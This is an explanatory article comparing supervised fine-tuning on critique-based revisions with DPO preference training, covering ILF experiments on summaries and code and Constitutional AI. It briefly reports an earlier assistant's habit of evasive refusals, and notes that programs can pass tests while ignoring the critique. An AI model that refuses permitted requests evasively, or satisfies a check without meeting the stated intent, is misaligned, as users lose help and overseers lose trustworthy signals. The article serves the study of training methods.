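# Training on critiques: corrected demonstrations compared with preference objectives

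## Two ways to train a model on a critique

A critique is a statement in words of what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it. Both people and other language models write critiques of a language model's answers. Developers use them in post-training, the stage after a model's general training on large amounts of text, to shape how the model responds to requests. A training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower another number called the loss. A critique is text, so it can't serve as the loss directly. The usual workaround is to write a revision, a new version of the answer that acts on the critique.

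Developers can train a model on the revision in two ways. They can treat it as a corrected demonstration and train the model to reproduce it from the prompt alone. Or they can combine it with the flawed original as a preference pair and train the model to favour the revision. Both methods start from the same two texts, but they can produce quite different models.

Suppose a user asks when Apollo 11 landed and who walked on the Moon. The model answers: "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. All three crew members, Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins, walked on the surface." A reader objects, "Collins stayed in orbit." The revision reads: "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit."

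### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, express as a product with one factor per token:

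$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the prefix (the tokens before position $t$), and $\theta$ the model's parameters. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

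Real answers have very small probabilities, since even a thirty-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.04. To keep the arithmetic readable, suppose instead that the flawed Apollo answer has probability 0.60, the revision 0.05, and all other answers together 0.35.

### Imitating the revision

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given target answer, token by token. With the revision $y^+$ as the target, the loss is

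$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, this comes to 3.00 at a probability of 0.05 and 1.61 at 0.20. The formula includes neither the critique nor the original, so the critique can influence the model only through the wording of the revision.

The gradient of a loss measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest model, the original, the revision and "everything else" each have their own adjustable score, and these scores determine their probabilities. One SFT step raises the revision's score in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. It lowers the original's score in proportion to 0.60 and the score of everything else in proportion to 0.35. A step of size 1 raises the revision's probability from 0.05 to 0.18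 and lowers the original's from 0.60 to 0.47.

So the original answer's probability falls, but only because it was the highest. Training would have pushed down a good answer at 0.60 just as much.

In a real network all answers share parameters, so the probability of the original answer may not fall at first. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer while small models, of up to about 3 billion parameters, went through SFT. The target's probability rose throughout. Rephrasings of the target became more likely early on because they resembled it, then less likely once that effect weakened and the need for probabilities to sum to 1 dominated. Ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start. An original that shares most of its words with the revision also resembles the target, so early SFT may well raise the probability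 of the answer the critic complained about.

### Preferring the revision to the original

Preference-margin objectives put the original into the loss. The most used of them is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older and heavier procedure. That procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons of answers. It then trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, at the optimum of this problem, the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. For one pair the loss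 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

and training averages it over all pairs. The flawed original is $y^-$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before DPO begins. The square bracket holds the margin: how much the revision has gained since then, in log-probability, minus how much the original has gained. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the scaled margin into a probability that a rater would prefer the revision. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. In the older procedure it priced departures from the reference model, and with a small $\beta$ the margin has to grow a long way before the loss drops much.

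The gradient of this loss pushes the log-probability of the revision up and that of the original down with equal weight, and the loss has no term for any other answer. The weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so pairs the model already separates well contribute less.

DPO also doesn't train on the opening that the two answers share. Both Apollo answers begin with the same sentence about the landing date, so its tokens contribute equally to both halves of the margin and cancel. DPO starts training at the first word that differs, which is "Neil" in one answer and "All" in the other. SFT still raises the probability of the date sentence, which nobody had criticised.

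### A wider margin with a less likely revision

DPO scores only the difference between two changes, so several combinations of changes can satisfy it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three: the revision's probability rises while the original's falls, both rise but the revision's rises more, or both fall but the original's falls more. The numbers below show the third case, with $\beta = 0.1$, beside a better outcome and the SFT step from above.

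| State of the model | Original | Revision | Everything else | Margin | DPO loss | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.693 | 3.00 |
| Both answers fall | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 2.08 | 0.595 | 3.22 |
| The revision rises | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 0.595 | 1.61 |
| One SFT step | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.619 | 1.70 |

In the second row, the original's probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value and the revision's to four fifths. The ratio of the two changes is 8, and its natural logarithm is 2.08. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.208, $\sigma(0.208)$ is about 0.552, and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.595. The loss has improved even though the model is now less likely to give the corrected answer than it was before training.

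The third row has the same DPO loss, although the revision is four times as likely as at the start. Of the two losses, only the SFT loss differs between these rows. In both rows the flawed original remains one and a half times as likely as the revision, because DPO rewards change relative to the reference model and does not require the revision to end up more likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The paper calls it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good, such as a paraphrase in which Collins "remained aboard the command module", and catastrophic if it goes to something much worse. For example, DPO training that favours "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

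In the simple model with a separate score for each answer, DPO raises the revision's score, lowers the original's and leaves the rest unchanged, which produces the third row and never the second. Razin and colleagues proved a matching result for a linear model with single-token answers and a fixed internal representation of the prompt, where the preferred answer's probability cannot fall. Displacement requires the representations to change during training. Their analysis attributes it to pairs whose two answers have similar representations in the network, because lowering the probability of one then pulls down the other's.

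In their experiments, displacement was linked to how similar the two texts were in the network's internal representations, and the number of edits between them did not predict it. So although revisions are meant to resemble their originals, a small number of edits does not by itself suggest that displacement will occur.

Ren's thesis proposes a different mechanism, the "squeezing effect". Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves most of the freed probability to whichever output was already most likely. Raising the preferred answer's probability cancels this effect where the two answers share a prefix. The cancellation weakens after they diverge, and the effect accumulates over many tokens and training pairs. On this account, the effect is fairly weak at first for critique data, because the original answer is usually one the model was likely to write. It grows stronger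 as training lowers the original's probability.

### Whose words the model learns from

Zhao and colleagues sort post-training methods by where the text comes from. On-policy learning uses text sampled from the current model. Off-policy learning uses text from any other source, including people, stronger models, and earlier versions of the same model. A critique dataset usually mixes the two. In the Apollo example, the original came from the current model, at least when the data were fresh, and the revision came from someone else. If the model instead wrote the revision itself with the critique in its prompt, the revision is the model's own text, but it was sampled with a critique that won't be in the prompt when the model is used.

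The worry about off-policy targets comes from imitation learning, in which machines learn tasks from an expert's recorded behaviour. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert's own behaviour leads to. Over a task of $T$ steps, such a learner can make up to about $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average, because a mistake at any step can lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is up to about 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

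For a language model, the situation is the prefix, the text so far. SFT on the revision computes each token's loss given the revision's earlier words, but in use the model continues from words it chose itself. After training, the model may still open its second sentence with "All three crew members". It could still finish that sentence correctly ("flew to the Moon, but only two walked on it"), but the revision contains no such prefix, so training on it gives the model no direct practice in recovering. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to SFT on fixed expert text in general.

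Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is an algorithm that runs the learner, records what the expert would do in the situations the learner reached, adds those actions to the training data and repeats. If the expert can recover from the learner's errors, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the quadratic growth can be avoided under certain conditions. The learner's shortfall need not grow with length if the total reward stays in a fixed range and the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, trains with the logarithmic loss (the SFT loss) and uses the same parameters at every step.

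Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, then dropped the assumption that the learner can represent its target. Error again grew with length, even when much better parameters existed, and no change to the token-by-token loss could fully remove this growth. They say the problem may arise, for example, when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. It may therefore affect a small model that learns from a much stronger model's revisions, but probably not a model that learns from light corrections of its own text.

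*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) provides direct evidence that the source of the training text can matter when the loss is held fixed. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, using either fresh samples from the current model or a fixed dataset. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fresh samples shortened the reasoning quickly and preserved accuracy, while the fixed dataset shortened it only modestly and performance dropped substantially. The experiment used no critiques, so it doesn't show how well the training targets convey a correction.

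Preference training also has this problem. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference loss can rank the revision above the original while leaving both improbable. Partly for this reason, many developers run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, so the two routes are often stages of one procedure.

### Four questions to ask of each experiment

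Fidelity is the degree to which a revision fixes the problems named in the critique and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Suppose the Apollo revision had corrected the passage about Collins but moved the landing to 21 July. SFT would train the model to give the wrong date, and DPO would train it to prefer the wrong date to the right one. If the revision also added a harmless paragraph on lunar geology, DPO would reward that paragraph along with the correction, since nothing in the preference pair marks which change the critic asked for.

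The writer may be a person, a stronger model, or the trained model itself with the critique in its prompt. What counts is the writer's skill relative to the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine preferred answers worth 8 out of 10 and rejected ones worth 6, given to a model that usually produces 9s. The preference is correct, and raising the preferred answer still makes the model worse. (Their anchored objectives, which control whether each answer's probability goes up or down, come up later with their experiments.)

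Distribution mismatch is the gap between the training targets and what the model would produce from the prompt alone. Using a better writer tends to widen this gap, because the writer's text sounds less like the model's. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a separate rewriter to restate expert answers in the base model's style before SFT, but rewriting may lose part of the correction. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the teacher's text unchanged and gives more weight to the tokens that the student could plausibly have produced.

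Generalization is how training affects a model's answers to new prompts. On Apollo 12, Pete Conrad and Alan Bean walked on the Moon while Richard Gordon stayed in orbit. After training on the Apollo 11 revision, a model might become more careful about who left the lander, or it might wrongly say that Collins stayed in orbit again. Neither loss includes an Apollo 12 example, so the outcome depends on how the update spreads through shared parameters. This spread can be harmful. In the SFT experiments in Ren's thesis, the model grew more likely throughout training to answer one training question with the answer to another.

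## Imitation learning from language feedback: summaries and code

The most direct way to train on a critique is to have a model write the revision and then run SFT on that revision, as imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) does. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues first tried it on summaries in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), with 100 critiques they wrote themselves. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues collected 5,000 critiques from paid annotators. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues applied the method to computer programs in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023). The models are old (the main one, GPT-3, dates from 2020), so the absolute scores matter less than the comparisons.

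### One round of ILF

A round starts with a prompt, such as a Reddit post that needs a summary. A model answers, and a person writes a critique. A writer model takes the prompt, answer and critique and produces several revisions, and a selection step keeps one. SFT then trains the first model to produce the chosen revision from the prompt alone. The next round samples new answers from the updated model and collects new critiques.

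If the trained model also writes the revisions, ILF amounts to fine-tuning on the answers of a self-teacher. But in the summary experiments, both the original summaries and the revisions came from FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI's interface did not allow fine-tuning of FeedME, so the researchers trained the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which meant the critiques described FeedME's mistakes rather than those of the model being trained.

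For each training post, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, wrote a critique of a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The critique had to address the single most important shortcoming. Missing information was the subject of 77% of the critiques, and factual accuracy was the subject of 16%. Annotators took about 183 seconds on average to write a critique, 196 to write a summary, and 62 to choose between two summaries. For texts this short, writing a critique was therefore barely easier than writing a summary, although a common argument for critiques is that criticising is easier than doing.

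### Choosing among five revisions

The selection step is ILF's check on fidelity. For summaries, the selector is FeedME again. Its prompt contains the original, the critique and one revision, followed by a question such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

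Scheurer and colleagues averaged this score over five wordings of the question and kept the highest-scoring of five revisions.

To test the selector, human evaluators ranked revisions for 200 development posts. The researchers then measured how often the selected revision beat a randomly chosen one, with a tie as half a win, so choosing at random would score 50%. The selector scored 56.0%, with a standard error of 3.0 points, and the individual wordings ranged from 50.0% to 58.0%. Always taking the longest revision scored 65.0%, even though that rule ignores the critique and the selector was meant to enforce it. This result is plausible because most critiques were about missing information, and the original summaries averaged 29 tokens, compared with 41 for the annotators' own.

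The 2022 version instead picked the revision whose numerical representation was most similar to the critique's. This worked when the researchers wrote the critiques, because they often spelled out what a better summary would contain, but it scored 48.3% on the annotators' more varied critiques.

These win rates measure quality, but a revision can improve a summary without fixing the problem the critic named. The researchers therefore also asked crowd workers whether revisions for 500 other posts addressed the critique's most important point. Revisions written without the critique did so 30.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for those written with it and 57.4% after selection. If the training set was similar, more than two in five of its target summaries left the main complaint unresolved.

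Much of this shortfall seems to come from the selector. If each revision had an independent 49.6% chance of fixing the main point, at least one of the five would fix it about 97% of the time. Revisions of the same summary surely succeed and fail together to some extent, so the true ceiling is below 97%, but probably well above 57%.

A small artificial task measured whether a revision left the rest of the text unchanged, which neither test did. The model had to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else, and only an exact match counted. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, FeedME 35.8%, and a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters 8.2%. Each model had a single attempt, with no selection.

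### The argument that ILF is Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution and reweights it by evidence. Scheurer and colleagues take the model's current distribution over answers as the prior, and as evidence the supposition that the answer is good:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

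Sampling from this posterior directly is impractical, so ILF draws from a substitute. With $f$ for the critique and $\pi_\psi$ for the writer, the chance that the procedure produces a given revision, before selection, is

$$q(y^+ \mid x) = \sum_{y^-,\, f} \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y^-)\; \pi_\psi(y^+ \mid x, y^-, f)$$

Expectation-maximization then alternates two steps. The first brings the substitute closer to the posterior by using critiques and favouring revisions with a high score $R$. The second fits the model to samples from the substitute, and this step is SFT on the revisions.

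The second step holds without further assumptions. The first assumes that the original answers are already reasonable, the critiques are informative, the writer acts on them, and $R$ rises with quality. It also assumes that the writer and the trained model are the same, which was not the case in the experiments. Schemes of this kind guarantee that no round makes the objective worse, but only if the first step improves the substitute. The paper gives an informal argument that it should, but no proof.

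A second derivation appears in the same paper and in Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal article that merged the two 2023 studies. It starts from an ideal distribution in which an answer's probability is proportional to $\exp(\kappa R)$, where the constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply quality counts. Fitting the model to that ideal means training on revisions with weights equal to the ideal probability divided by $q$. Nobody can compute $q$, so the derivation treats it as the same for every sampled revision, on the grounds that good critiques make all the revisions about equally good. (If they were equally good, there would be nothing to select.)

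Finally, it lets $\kappa$ grow without limit. If two revisions score 0.9 and 0.8, their weights are about 0.52 and 0.48 with $\kappa = 1$, and 0.993 and 0.007 with $\kappa = 50$. In the limit, only the top revision counts, so the loss becomes ordinary SFT on the best revision for each prompt.

The journal article acknowledges that language feedback "simply allows us easier access to these refinements". The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect training on a revision to work better than training on an equally good answer obtained another way. It also relies entirely on $R$, which in practice was the selector with the 56% win rate. Both papers contrast ILF's diverse set of good answers with reinforcement learning's search for the single best one, but keeping only one revision per prompt gives up much of that diversity. The contrast is also weaker than it appears because rejection sampling,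 which keeps only the samples that pass a check, is a special case of a reinforcement learning objective, as a later section explains.

### Summaries: human targets, comparisons and both signals

The main experiment ran one round of ILF on 5,000 posts. Evaluators compared the trained model's summaries of 698 new posts with human-written summaries and preferred the model's 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for SFT on the annotators' ideal summaries, 27.3% for SFT on FeedME's uncorrected summaries, and 22.5% for FeedME itself.

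The paper presents this as a win over human demonstrations, but the standard errors are about 1.7 points each, so the 2.4-point lead is roughly the size of the noise in the difference. When evaluators judged the same ILF and human-target summaries again, alongside other competitors, the scores were 36.0% and 35.4%, which looks like a tie.

ILF's tie with training on the human targets needs explaining, because the human targets were clearly better texts than the selected revisions ILF trained on. Evaluators preferred the human targets to the originals 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the selected revisions.

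When FeedME revised summaries without critiques, its revisions beat the originals 59.4% of the time. Adding critiques raised this to 63.9%, and selection raised it further to 69.1%. The researchers never trained a model on the revisions written without critiques, so the critiques' effect on the final model is unknown.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 to write both the critique and the revision, given a post and an original summary. Its summaries beat the human reference only 26.1% of the time, ten percentage points below plain ILF in the same evaluation. They suggest that producing both texts was too hard for this model or required more data.

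Learning from comparisons did considerably better. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the annotators' choices between two summaries, sampled 64 summaries per post from FeedME, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These summaries beat the human reference 45.1% of the time. Applying the same best-of-64 step to the ILF model raised the figure to 50.8%, level with the human summaries. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that critiques and comparisons carry complementary information. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, because it lacks a control that applies best-of-64 sampling to the model trained on human summaries.

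This is also not a comparison of the two training routes. Best-of-64 improves answers by drawing 64 samples for each, without changing the language model's parameters. The reward model was trained on pairs of uncorrected summaries, not on originals paired with their revisions. The experiments predate DPO, and none of them included a model trained to prefer the revision to the original.

Comparisons also have a practical advantage. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, the researchers' own overview of the two 2023 papers, points out that a reward model can score new answers indefinitely once people have supplied the data. Each new ILF target, however, needs another critique.

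In tests with 100 critiques per round, further rounds gave mixed results. A model trained for two rounds won 53.2% of comparisons with one that had received a second batch of first-round revisions instead. Against models trained from scratch on the same number of first-round revisions, the two-round model won 49.4% and the three-round model 50.9%. A model trained from scratch on the pooled data from all three rounds did better, at 55.6%. The researchers suspect that a model trained in stages forgets earlier rounds, but they could not explain why pooling two rounds gave no gain (48.9%).

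### Code: a filter that can say no

Programs can be checked more strictly than summaries, because a unit test can run a program on a given input and compare the output with the right answer. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks, each with three unit tests. The model they trained, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, wrote 30 programs per task, and on 321 tasks none of them passed.

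For each of these tasks, annotators picked a failing program that looked easy to fix, wrote a critique, and made the smallest repair that passed the tests. One program was supposed to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list but added the three lowest numbers of any sign. In the critique, the annotator pointed this out and said to disregard negatives and zero. The repair added one line that removed them. After checks on the critiques and the size of the edits, 195 examples remained. Each took an average of 27 minutes and cost an average of $23.

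With one worked example in its prompt and ten attempts per program, CodeGen fixed only 13.8% of the programs. This fell to 4.0% when the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each program came with the wrong one, which suggests that the relevant critiques helped. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeGen on 44 human repairs to serve as the refinement model, and the ten-attempt rate rose to 47%. The refinement model's success rate fell as critiques covered more bugs.

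This refinement model wrote 30 repairs for each of 128 other tasks. At least one repair passed for 78 of them (61%), and one passing repair per task, picked at random, became a training target. SFT then trained a fresh copy of CodeGen to produce these targets from the task description alone. The alternatives below that use reference programs or human repairs covered the same 78 tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. Both were measured on 100 new tasks. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rows come from the 2024 article by Chen and colleagues.

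| Programs used as SFT targets | Who wrote the critiques | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | – | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's reference programs | – | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs by people | People | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the fine-tuned CodeGen | People | 36% | 68% |
| Repairs by GPT-3.5 | People | 34% | 68% |
| Repairs by GPT-4 | People | 32% | 65% |
| Repairs by InstructGPT | InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

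Training on model-written repairs beat training on human-written ones by only three percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars. ILF also drew on 44 extra human repairs, which were used to train the model that wrote its repairs. Training on any set of repairs based on human critiques beat training on the reference programs by ten points or more, whether a person, GPT-4 or a small model wrote the repairs. The choice of writer made little difference here, given a sound critique and a test to discard failures.

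Critiques by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, were much less useful than human critiques. InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the repairs for up to 200 tasks, and the researchers trained only on repairs that passed the tests. The results still fell short of ILF. Of 50 InstructGPT critiques, 14% identified nothing to fix in a failing program and 8% were unrelated to the program. Yet its repairs were often correct even when its critique was wrong. Following those critiques would have produced bad repairs, so the test filter favored repairs that ignored them. The researchers expected the gap between human and model critiques to narrow as models improved.

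### Whether closer targets are easier to learn

Both 2023 papers attribute the success of revisions as targets to a smaller distribution mismatch, which leaves the model less to learn. Measurements in both papers only partly support this explanation.

Before any training, GPT-3's average loss on the summaries was 1.19 for FeedME's originals, 1.37 for the revisions and 1.61 for the human summaries. If these are losses per token, they correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The revisions are closer to GPT-3's own distribution than the human summaries are, but the originals are closest and were the least effective targets. The results would fit a trade-off in which the revisions are better than the originals and easier to learn than the human summaries, but three kinds of target are too few to establish it.

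The paper's further evidence is that, after training, the ILF model had a much lower loss on new revisions than the human-target model had on new human summaries. This is weak evidence by itself, because the revisions were already more predictable than the human summaries before training. One model wrote all the revisions, while 31 annotators wrote the human summaries.

ILF changed GPT-3 more than training on human summaries did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if closer targets require less change. The researchers measured the KL divergence, or how far one distribution lies from another, between the model before and after training. On text from the trained models, it was 1.10 for ILF, 0.83 for the original summaries and 0.55 for human summaries. (The paper's prose puts human summaries second, but its table puts them last.) The researchers call the result surprising and suggest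 that the larger change may partly explain the larger gains. The models generated this text freely, with no Reddit post in the prompt, so the comparison may have little bearing on summarizing.

For code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. The distributions looked similar for reference programs, human repairs and model-written repairs, but more of the reference programs had perplexities above 100. They suggest that these unusual programs made the reference set harder to learn from.

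Closeness to the model's distribution could account for the gap between reference programs and repairs. Human repairs are close to it because annotators copied the model's program and changed as little as they could. It seems to matter more that the target began as the model's own attempt than that a model finished it. The analysis leaves out InstructGPT's repairs, which passed the same tests but improved the model less. If their perplexity had been low, closeness could not be the explanation.

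### When a wrong revision passes

The two selection steps differ in accuracy and in whether they can reject every candidate. The unit tests threw out every failing repair, so the 39% of tasks without a passing one contributed nothing to training. The summary selector always kept the highest-scoring of five summaries, even if all five were bad. A minimum score would have allowed it to reject all five, but only as reliably as the score reflected their actual quality.

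Even a perfectly accurate selector would accept the Apollo revision with the wrong landing date, because that text incorporates the feedback about Collins. Nothing later in the round corrects the date, and the next critique may be about something else. Sampling more revisions doesn't necessarily help, because the selector picks the one it scores highest, which may be one it overrates.

Unit tests can miss errors too. The sample test included with the task about positive numbers contains no zeros or negatives, so the faulty program passes it. Chen and colleagues also note that a program can pass every test without using the critique. That may be harmless when training a programmer's assistant. But where the critique is the only statement of what people want, as with tone or caution, an output that ignores it can't be checked against anything else.

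A person could check each revision, but this would take extra work, and the check would be only as reliable as that person's judgement. The researchers concede in their overview that ILF may not be reliable unless people find ways to supervise work they cannot fully evaluate themselves.

Two other methods avoid the rewriting step, and with it the writer's errors, but still depend on the feedback being right. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) trained a feedback model to identify which of an agent's own actions were productive, and the agent imitated those. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for simulated robots and vehicles partly through a loss computed on the critique text itself.

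## Constitutional AI: revisions as targets, then as preference pairs

ILF worked best when people wrote the critiques. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise its own answers instead, guided by a short list of written principles that they called a constitution. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but nobody labelled which answers were harmful.

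Constitutional AI starts with SFT on revisions. It then trains the resulting model with reinforcement learning, using a second model's judgements of which of two answers is less harmful. Both answers are newly sampled, so these pairs do not compare an original answer with its revision. Other researchers later used the critique-and-revision procedure to build preference pairs of originals and their revisions.

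Bai and colleagues developed Constitutional AI partly to train a model that would engage with sensitive questions and explain its objections. Anthropic's earlier assistant often answered such questions with "I can't answer that", because it had learned from human comparisons that rewarded evasive replies.

### Four rounds of self-criticism

Anthropic generated the critiques and revisions with a model of up to 52 billion parameters that it had tuned only for helpfulness, so the model readily complied with harmful requests. The model first replied to a red-teaming prompt, which is written to provoke a harmful answer. It then followed one fixed instruction to criticise its reply and another to rewrite it. In the next round, it repeated both steps on the revision.

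Each of the 16 principles paired a critique request with a matching revision request, and the researchers drew one principle at random for each round. Many were nearly interchangeable requests to find and remove harmful content, but some were narrower, such as one about whether the reply suits young children. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers put worked examples in its prompt.

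One prompt in the paper asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first recommends going at a busy time and taking small items such as candy and batteries. Its first critique is that this is practical advice for committing a crime. The first revision advises against theft, calls it unethical and illegal, and mentions food banks and assistance programmes.

In the second round, the model writes that this answer is "perfect" but still revises it, with hardly any changes. In the third, it writes that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. In the fourth, apparently under the principle about children, the critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for them, and the final revision leaves out the law, contrary to the third critique. The first revision had already made nearly all the useful changes. Bai and colleagues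 found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements.

Constitutional AI ran four rounds of revision on 182,831 red-teaming prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. To preserve helpfulness, it added two ordinary answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 harmless requests, or about 271,000 more targets. It then used SFT to train a pretrained model with no earlier tuning for one pass over this mixture. Revisions from all four rounds served as targets, without the selection among revisions that ILF uses.

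Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation. They judged the SFT model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only model, and more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How much the written critique adds

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions themselves with a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every round of revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The researchers warn that such reward models become less reliable at high scores, such as those of the later revisions. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score, but they expected it to make the revisions more varied.

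"Constitutional AI" also compares revisions written after a critique with revisions requested directly. Smaller models' revisions were less harmful when the models wrote a critique first, but the critique made almost no difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses.

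The wording of the revision requests probably explains this. A typical request tells the model to remove "any and all" harmful, unethical or illegal content, so a capable model knows what to do even if the critique is wrong. Such a general request would not help with the Apollo answer, because it does not indicate that Collins stayed in orbit. The result applies to broad faults that the model can recognise for itself, and is weak evidence about critiques that supply information the model lacks. The test also scored only the revisions. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques for their main experiments, mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, and did not report training a second model on revisions written without them.

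More recent versions of the procedure are meant to tie the revision more closely to the critique. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which ran SFT on revised answers with a Mistral model, required each critique to list the changes needed and told the reviser to use only that critique. But in the same prompt it also told the reviser to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short, and those instructions apply whatever the critique contains.

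### Preferences between two fresh answers

For the second stage, the SFT model generated two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained one, then received the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn from a separate list of 16, and was prompted to choose option A or B. The label was A's share of the total probability the feedback model gave to the two letters, the same calculation as in ILF's selector. For example, probabilities of 0.30 for "A" and 0.10 for "B" give a label of 0.75.

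The remaining steps were the same as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Keeping the label as a fraction worked much better than rounding it to 0 or 1. With a label of 0.75, the usual loss for reward models is lowest when the rewards of the two answers differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. With a label of 0.99, the best gap is 4.6, and with a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its reasoning usually committed it to one answer, which pushed the label close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the best gap at about 0.4. Without the cap, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

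Crowdworkers judged the models from the second stage significantly less harmful than both the SFT model and the models trained on human labels for harm, and they were almost never evasive. The comparison with human labels is somewhat lopsided, though, because Bai and colleagues told the evaluators to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive reply when both were harmless, while the human labels for harm were collected when raters favoured evasion.

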